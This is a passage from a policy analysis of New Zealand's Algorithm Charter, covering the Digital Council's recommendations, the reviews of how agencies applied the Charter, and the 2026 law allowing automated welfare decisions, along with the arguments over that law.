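They did not think publication would be enough. They also wanted to ask questions, challenge decisions and, where possible, talk to someone face to face.

### Māori perspectives on trust

The Te Kotahi researchers questioned whether trust was the right subject. West, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*, reported that the Māori language has no full equivalent of the English word. Brainbox had defined trust as being vulnerable in the face of risk while still expecting a good outcome. The experts at the wānanga thought it unreasonable to expect Māori to trust the government in this way, given their history with it. They asked what the government was doing to show that it was trustworthy. The Council kept trust as its theme but acknowledged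 that it might not be the best one in every context.

West and colleagues also described how an accurate algorithm could make an existing inequality worse, which is why checking accuracy is not enough. A New Zealand tool called nzRISK estimates a patient's chance of dying after surgery. Being Māori raises the estimated risk about as much as being nearly ten years older. In a hypothetical example, hospitals use the tool to bring forward operations for low-risk patients. Māori, who already have poorer access to specialists, could then wait longer for surgery.

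Their argument about ROC*ROI is weaker. They cite tests by Tom Hemopo, who took the tool to the Waitangi Tribunal. Hemopo entered records that were identical except for ethnicity, and Māori offenders still scored higher, although Corrections had reportedly reduced the weight of ethnicity to zero. West and colleagues attribute the difference to other variables that stand in for ethnicity, but those variables would have the same values in otherwise identical records, so they cannot explain it. Either ethnicity still counted or the tests were flawed.

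The experts at the wānanga called for a strong Māori regulatory body. They also suggested a digital forum of iwi that would oversee the building of ADM systems and might have the first right to build them. The meeting's six recommendations were milder, and included equity assessments for algorithms, Māori participation when agencies assess their own algorithms, and partnership in the governance of projects. The Council adopted all six, but neither its recommendations nor the meeting's included a Māori regulator.

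### The Council's judgement of the Charter

The Digital Council thought the Charter covered "many of the key areas" that participants and experts had raised, and praised the effort behind it. It objected that the Charter was voluntary and had no reporting or monitoring to support it. It had also heard clear concerns from the wānanga and from Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, that the Charter did too little to protect Māori. The Council cited West and colleagues' point that the risk matrix leaves a lot of room for judgement about what counts as "high risk".

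These were criticisms of the Charter's design. The Charter was only a few months old, and the Council said it was not yet clear how agencies would apply it. The workshops were about the scenarios, so they were not a direct test of the Charter either. But the participants' requests can be compared with its six commitments:

| What participants wanted | Closest Charter commitment | How far it goes |
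|---|---|---|
| Plain information about how agencies use algorithms | Transparency | Mostly meets the request, but an agency does not have to tell each person affected |
| The criteria, weightings and code | Transparency | Leaves the level of detail to the agency |
| A role in designing systems, or control over them | Partnership; People | Promises consultation and a Māori perspective, but no share in decisions |
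| Teams that include people like them | None | Not covered |
| Data about strengths and aspirations | Data | Covers bias and limitations, but not what agencies should collect |
| Consent and control over personal data | None | Left to other rules, such as the Privacy Act |
| Regular testing and maintenance | Privacy, ethics and human rights | Largely meets the request through regular peer review |
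| A way to ask questions and challenge decisions, preferably with a person | Human oversight | Provides a contact and a channel for appeals, but does not promise that a person will decide the appeal |
| Clear rules that someone enforces | None | Not covered |

The Charter comes closest to meeting the requests for information and technical care. It does much less for people who wanted authority over a system, or who wanted an outside body to enforce the rules. Some requests were for things that no algorithm charter could provide. For example, a better explanation of the youth support tool would not improve the help a school leaver receives.

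West and colleagues were also unconvinced by the officials' reason for leaving Māori data sovereignty out of the final text, because developers train models on data, so authority over the data affects what the algorithm learns. They found the text's promise to embed a te ao Māori perspective ambiguous. The Māori version suggests maintaining that perspective throughout an algorithm's development and operation, while the English could mean something weaker.

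### The seven recommendations

The Council made seven recommendations to the government:

1. Fund three to five data or ADM projects led by communities, for two to three years plus maintenance, including at least one led by Māori.
2. Fund one public sector team to apply all the relevant frameworks to a single project, in an area with high stakes and low trust, and publish what it learns.
3. Establish a public sector ADM hub.
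4. Work with Māori, communities and businesses on best practice for private companies, with formal rules where necessary. The Council thought blanket regulation was unlikely to suit such varied uses.
5. Carry out Te Kotahi's six recommendations across the public sector.
6. Build a more diverse digital workforce.
7. Improve the digital skills and knowledge of public sector leaders.

The second recommendation addresses a problem that the Council found throughout government. Agencies already had plenty of principles but applied them unevenly, and nobody had shown how to follow them all at once. A worked example could have helped agencies that did not know how to comply with the Charter, though it would have done less about those that were unwilling.

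The hub was the Council's main proposal for coordination and oversight. A small, properly funded team would begin by finding out where agencies used ADM and sharing what it learned. It would also collect the existing frameworks and identify where agencies needed more guidance. Anyone inside or outside government could bring it questions, concerns or complaints.

The Digital Council suggested that, after a review, the hub could also fill gaps in the frameworks in partnership with Māori, develop guidance, and ensure that projects had appropriate governance and followed Te Tiriti and human rights principles. The last item on the Council's list was "considering a monitoring and compliance function".

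Even the first phase would have filled some of the Charter's gaps. Under the Charter, each agency names its own contact point, which is little use to someone who does not know which agency's algorithm or data influenced a decision. A single contact point would solve that problem, and its staff might also notice the same fault in complaints about several agencies. The first phase would also have given the government a central overview of its algorithms, which officials had identified as missing in 2018, although the Council did not specify a public register.

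In the first phase, nobody would have checked an agency's risk ratings or required it to report on its progress. The hub was also much weaker than the regulator the University of Otago had proposed.

A team that started small could probably have begun without new legislation, and it would have been easier to design a monitoring system after finding out what needed monitoring. But a government could also set up the hub, say it had followed the recommendation, and never give the hub any role in compliance.

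The Council also asked for a small team to coordinate all seven recommendations and for a plan to track progress on them. It warned that carrying them out "on a shoestring" would fail.

### The government's response and the Council's closure

The Council gave its report to David Clark, the Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications and Minister of Statistics, in late 2020, according to New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*, an essay by the report's drafters. It published the report in April 2021. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Govt urged to keep algorithms in check* that Clark said at the Dunedin launch that the government supported all seven recommendations in principle. The Council welcomed this support, which did not commit the government to funding the recommendations.

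In a May 2021 briefing, released alongside the *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics*, Stats NZ cited the Digital Council's research as evidence that New Zealanders needed greater assurance and protection. In September, at Clark's request, Stats NZ advised on a body similar to Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It also suggested that Cabinet strengthen the GCDS's mandate and set up a monitoring and reporting regime for the ethical use of data. These measures would have provided more oversight than the first phase of the hub.

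A year later there was still no hub, and the New Zealand Government's *2022/23 Action Plan for the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* (2022) did not include one among its 11 flagship initiatives. The plan listed data ethics and artificial intelligence as an area for future work without dedicated resources, and said the government would "continue to explore the merits" of a centre. One flagship initiative, a Māori data governance model, overlapped with the fifth recommendation but did not result from the Council's work, because Stats NZ and the Data Iwi Leaders Group had already put a proposal for it on their 2020 work programme.

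Clark closed the Council in December 2022. According to Inside Government's *Digital Council to be shut down*, Clark said that government digital work had been "disparate" when the Council began and had since improved considerably, partly because of its advice. The Council had helped shape the inclusion and trust sections of the new Digital Strategy, and Clark thought it was appropriate to close the group now that the strategy had been delivered. A new Digital Executive Board of four public service chief executives, with one independent adviser, would lead the strategy's implementation.

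Clark's explanation is reasonable for the strategy, but it does not account for the ADM recommendations. The Council had offered to help carry them out and wanted a diverse range of affected people to take part. The new board consisted mostly of the heads of agencies, some of which used the algorithms in question. Clark also mentioned plans for an independent group of data ethics experts and a centre to open in 2023, which might have replaced some of the outside advice. But three months earlier, the government had described the centre as an idea it was still exploring.

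*The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a critique of New Zealand's AI policy, describes the Council's report as "shelved". This fairly describes the outcome, though there is no public record of a decision to reject the recommendations. Brown and Pendergrast gave a more measured account in 2024. They said the government had not directly implemented the recommendations as suggested, some initiatives addressed similar themes, and many of the problems persisted. Their account carries particular weight because they were members of the research team and had good reason to point to successes.

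Ministers supported the recommendations in principle but then let most of them lapse. This may have felt familiar to the participants. According to the report, many of the people the Council wanted to hear from had helped researchers and government before and had seen little progress in return.

The Data Ethics Advisory Group's *Meeting summaries 2023* (2023) show that Stats NZ had an Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation by November 2023. However, the coordination the Council wanted from the hub was still missing in April 2026, when the Law Commission (2026) announced a review of automated decision-making in government and warned that agencies could take a "siloed approach" to its risks.

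## The Charter in practice from 2021 to 2026

By December 2021, 27 agencies had signed the Algorithm Charter, up from 21 at the launch. That month the consultancy Taylor Fry completed the promised review of the Charter's first year, which Stats NZ had commissioned.

### The first-year review

Taylor Fry held 25 interviews, 15 with the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms and 10 with outside experts. It also sent questionnaires to other agencies, including some that had not signed the Charter, and read internal and public documents. It did not test any algorithms. The terms of reference excluded any evaluation of outcomes, as well as changes to the Charter's text, its voluntary status or its restriction to the public sector. The review is therefore useful for understanding how agencies were coping with the Charter, but it could not establish whether their decisions had become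 fairer.

Taylor Fry found "almost universal support" for the Charter. This is less impressive than it sounds, because agencies valued the Charter partly for helping them manage public perception, and it had required little of most of them so far. They had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, but few had applied the commitments to particular algorithms. One sophisticated user of algorithms had declined to sign because it doubted it had the resources to comply.

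Some agencies changed their practices. The Ministry of Justice published a list of its operational algorithms with the purpose, users and risk rating of each, and the Police released a stocktake of theirs. Other agencies set up ethics committees, questioned suppliers more closely, or chose a simpler model over a more accurate one because staff could oversee it more easily. Other data ethics frameworks encouraged similar changes, so Taylor Fry could not always attribute them to the Charter, but it concluded that most of the agencies with online lists would not have published them without the Charter.

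The Charter did not define "algorithm", which caused confusion. Some agencies had hundreds of processes and struggled to decide which ones counted. They were unsure about business rules, models used for policy or funding, and tools that saved time without directly informing a decision. Taylor Fry still thought it better to have no definition and recommended more examples instead.

Some agencies ignored the risk matrix and used their own tools. Others worried that self-rating made the matrix too easy to "game". When agencies compared case studies, some thought the agency responsible for a key algorithm had underestimated its risk. These accounts come from officials who had to use the matrix, so they are good evidence for the Digital Council's complaint that it leaves a lot of room for judgement.

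The review also confirmed the Council's criticism that nobody monitored the Charter. Agencies had interpreted the commitments largely on their own, and public reporting was "fragmented and incomplete". People had very little opportunity to seek a remedy for a decision informed by an algorithm. Taylor Fry suggested that the government consider an oversight body and develop a public register, updated every year. It rated both ideas four out of five for importance, but the oversight body only one out of five for ease. Some of the experts proposed non-binding audits, similar to Archives New Zealand's audits of agencies' record keeping.

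Taylor Fry's review found that most agencies did not know what the partnership commitment to Māori required in practice. Agencies repeatedly approached the same small group of Māori data experts, often without paying them. This supports the Council's view that the Charter did too little for Māori, but the findings were limited because the terms of reference did not let Taylor Fry consider stronger protection in the Charter's text. The review was also not fully independent of the Council's research, because Colin Gavaghan had helped lead that research and was one of the review's ten experts.

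### A slow follow-up

In September 2022, RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported that the Charter had 28 signatories and that there was no action plan for the review's findings. Scott (2022), in *Algorithm Charter Review response*, an official information request, quotes a passage saying that Stats NZ told its minister in September 2021 that it was assessing its own use of algorithms against the Charter and intended to publish the results in early 2022. RNZ's story described that assessment as still under way.

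The Data Ethics Advisory Group, which had advised agencies on whether particular algorithms were suitable, could have filled part of the gap, but it stopped meeting after December 2020. Taylor Fry found that nobody was clear whether the group or the Government Chief Data Steward (GCDS) should oversee the Charter. The group was meeting again by 2023, still as an adviser.

The government then made support for the Charter one of its commitments to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that asks governments to publish plans for greater openness. The partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* lists three milestones: a network for signatories by June 2023, a plan for the review's most important recommendations by December 2023, and tools and guidance by December 2024. None involved monitoring or a public register. The partnership's reviewers rated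 the commitment's ambition as low and its early results as moderate.

The main result was the algorithm impact assessment (AIA) toolkit, which Stats NZ issued in December 2023. An agency begins with a short threshold assessment of whether an algorithm could have a material impact on people. If it could, the agency completes a longer assessment of the risks and safeguards. The toolkit addressed the complaints about the simple matrix and the uncertain scope, and gave agencies more practical detail than the Charter had. Agencies did not have to use it or publish their findings.

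By late 2025, two years after the toolkit came out, no agency had published a completed AIA, according to *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026). Johniel Bocacao wrote the paper as part of a master's project at Victoria University of Wellington and works at the injury insurer ACC, a Charter signatory.

Documents from the Ministry of Social Development are consistent with this. When someone asked for reviews of two automated processes, the ministry released compliance checklists and its own security, privacy, human rights and ethics assessments, but no AIA (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). ACC likewise produced a privacy impact assessment for its Agent Copilot tool in March 2025. These examples cover only two agencies. Others may have completed AIAs without publishing them, though unpublished assessments do little for the public transparency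 the Charter promised.

A search of signatories' websites in December 2025 found only one agency-wide stocktake, from the Ministry of Justice. The Police had published one by 2021, so the search may have missed some, or agencies may have removed old pages.

### Two sets of guidance

As agencies took up generative AI, the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) developed an AI framework for the public service and guidelines on responsible use. The Charter and its toolkit remained the responsibility of the GCDS. Bocacao and colleagues found that the two sets of guidance overlapped considerably, but each omitted useful material found in the other. An agency adopting an AI tool had to read and reconcile both. The Charter still applied to AI, but work on it had lagged behind the technology.

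The GCDO also appointed a panel of AI experts, which has no oversight powers, and committed to creating a central AI register by 2027. The register would partly meet Taylor Fry's 2021 recommendation, but if it covers only AI, it could leave out simple tools such as Immigration New Zealand's overstayer spreadsheet.

Bocacao and colleagues argue that the government already has the right basic laws for its own AI systems and mainly needs a single, clear manual. They rely heavily on the Official Information Act's right to reasons for a decision. In their view, an agency would breach the Act if its AI system left it unable to explain such a decision faithfully. But the right to reasons, like a right to complain, does little about errors that nobody notices. The paper's own account of the toolkit also shows that detailed guidance can go largely unused when no one enforces it.

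### The Privacy Commissioner's warning

The Ministry of Social Development, a Charter signatory, already automated decisions in 33 processes, according to a briefing it released (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). The ministry uses "automated decision-making" only for decisions without substantial human involvement, a narrower definition than the Digital Council's.

In January 2025 a parliamentary committee was considering a bill to expand the ministry's use of automation when people reapply for benefits. In a submission on the bill, the Privacy Commissioner (2025) repeated the office's call for the Privacy Act to include specific protections on automated decisions. The submission cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly issued hundreds of thousands of debts to people who had received income support. Liz MacPherson, who had been the GCDS during the 2018 review and was now Deputy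 Privacy Commissioner, signed the submission.

MacPherson was specifically concerned about the ministry's Automated Decision-Making Standard, the internal rules it must follow before automating a decision. The ministry developed the Standard in 2021, and MacPherson knew of no full review since. She wanted one before the new powers took effect on 1 July 2025.

The ministry told RNZ (2025) in April that it was reviewing the Standard in consultation with the Commissioner. But it did not issue the revised version until 7 May 2026, shortly before a legal deadline. In the meantime, it started automatically renewing some benefits when people reapplied after 26 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) confirmed this in August 2025 and said that it did not use automated decisions to detect fraud or impose sanctions.

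### The 2026 welfare law

On 29 May 2026 Parliament passed the much broader Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that the government had rushed it through under urgency. The bill had no select committee stage, so the public could not make submissions. It became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

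The law lets the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions it specifies. The official disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), describes three immediate uses:

| Process | Automated decision in the person's favour | Automated decision against the person |
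|---|---|---|
| Regular review of a benefit, usually every 52 weeks | Continue the benefit at the same rate if the person confirms that their details are correct | Suspend the benefit if the person does not reply in time |
| Medical review | Process a medical certificate if the person declares no changes | Suspend the benefit if the person does not reply in time |
| A dependent child turning 18 | None listed | Remove the child from the caregiver's benefit, which can reduce or stop the payment |

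Staff still handle regular reviews when someone reports a change. They also check some cases where a long period without changes looks unusual. Where practicable, the ministry has to give people at least 20 working days' notice before it needs their information.

The right-hand column shows a significant departure from earlier practice across government. When Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter in 2021, fully automated decisions were still mainly favourable or ones that people had opted into. On 1 July 2026 the ministry approved automated suspensions for two benefits paid to people caring for other people's children, the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) sets out the details. In September, the Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes (Modernisation* (2026) extended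 the changes for children turning 18 to nine welfare programmes.

### Safeguards without the Charter

The law requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commissioner as well as the Privacy Commissioner on its Standard, and it lists matters the Standard must consider. The revised version, New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), requires the ministry to:

- assess accuracy, bias and discrimination before automating a decision, and involve people substantially if it cannot reduce bias enough
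- tell the person the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge the decision
- have a person review any challenge, with the power to correct the decision and look beyond the automated part
- monitor each system regularly and check its compliance at least every three years.

These rules are stronger than the Charter's, particularly on human review of appeals, and the Standard has a basis in legislation.

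The ministry's 2023 Standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette as *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023), listed the Charter and the 2018 joint principles among the documents used to develop it. The 2026 version mentions neither, and the disclosure statement does not mention the Charter. Several of the Charter's ideas remain, including a contact point for the public and an explanation of the role of humans, so the Charter seems to have influenced the ministry's rules.

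The safeguards also have gaps. The chief executive can approve exceptions to the Standard, and the manager accountable for a process can accept any remaining risk of bias. The ministry presents its automation as a matter of simple rules. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, an explanation for clients, says that the ministry will automate decisions that need no discretion and that this is not generative AI. But the Standard also covers discretionary decisions and machine learning. The restriction to simple rules is therefore largely the ministry's policy, which a future government could change without replacing the Standard.

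### The arguments over the law

Officials argued that automation would free staff for work that needs a person, such as conversations about employment. They called it a "no-brainer" at a parliamentary hearing in June, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), Louise Upston, the Minister for Social Development and Employment, said the law did not change who was eligible for help. A quick automatic renewal is useful for someone whose circumstances have not changed.

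The critics were more concerned about mistakes and missed deadlines. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026) warned on behalf of the Green Party that people would lose support they were legally entitled to. The public service union, the PSA (2026), compared the law with Robodebt. The comparison is limited, because the New Zealand ministry plans to suspend payments when people do not reply, while Robodebt calculated debts that people did not owe. But both leave it to the person affected to respond or correct the error.

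That can be hard for people who are ill or disabled. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop automated notices about job opportunities for his wife, who has dementia. This is a single case and predates the law, but it shows that an accurate rule can still produce a pointless demand. The organisation wants the ministry to delay automating decisions on disability-related payments until there are stronger legal safeguards.

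CCS Disability Action also argued that a system designed to save money will create pressure to refuse people. The $157.9 million it cited comes from a wider package in the 2025 Budget. The ministry attributed only about $20.5 million over five years to this bill, all from the change for children turning 18. Some of that saving will come from families who no longer qualify, and some may come from families who qualify but do not reply. The disclosure statement does not give separate figures for the two groups.

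The statement has other weaknesses. The ministry said that no published inquiry or review had informed the policy or was relevant to it. This omits the Australian royal commission on Robodebt and the Digital Council's report, which discussed one of the ministry's tools. The ministry also acknowledged that it had not consulted Māori, although Māori are overrepresented in the welfare system. It expected its existing safeguards to be enough. The Charter's commitments apply to algorithms and not to drafting laws, so the lack of consultation did not clearly breach them, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to consult the people affected.

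The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the broader safeguards but, according to the Ministry of Social Development, remained concerned about such a general power to automate. The ministry thought the safeguards were sufficient. It may be right, but urgency removed the usual opportunity for outsiders to test its assurances.

### The business ministry's abandoned policy

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), another signatory, had no specific AI policy. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported in December that the ministry had stopped work on one in March. Also in March, MBIE received advice to expand AI "across all common processes" and first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public.

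MBIE had asked staff for their views on the AI policy, and they had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data sovereignty. MBIE decided to treat AI as business as usual and dropped the policy without telling them. Treating AI this way makes some sense, since existing rules on privacy and records apply whatever the technology, and another policy might have added to the duplication that Bocacao and colleagues described. But it left the staff's concerns without a clear answer. The Charter was little help, because it does not require signatories to have an AI policy or to report that they have abandoned one.

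### Pressure for firmer rules

AI in government became an election issue in 2026. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the New Zealand Labour Party promised an Office of AI to coordinate work across government, with a senior minister accountable for it. Labour also promised clear standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect others' lives. It did not say in the campaign statement whether the office would have power over individual agencies, a power the Charter lacks.

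The Law Commission's review of government ADM could lead to more lasting change. When the Commission announced the review in April 2026, it said New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use ADM lawfully and consistently. This implied that the voluntary approach had settled little in the almost six years since the Charter's launch.

The Law Commission will consider whether automated decision-making needs specific legislation and which safeguards should apply. Its terms of reference cover both fully automated systems and those that only inform a human decision, such as risk scores. They also include Māori data governance and sovereignty, which officials had left out of the Charter.

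Judith Collins, who had urged public service chief executives to embrace AI when she was a minister, was president of the Law Commission by August (Law Commission, 2026). The Commission makes its recommendations independently of the government. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028, about two years after the ministry began using its new powers.
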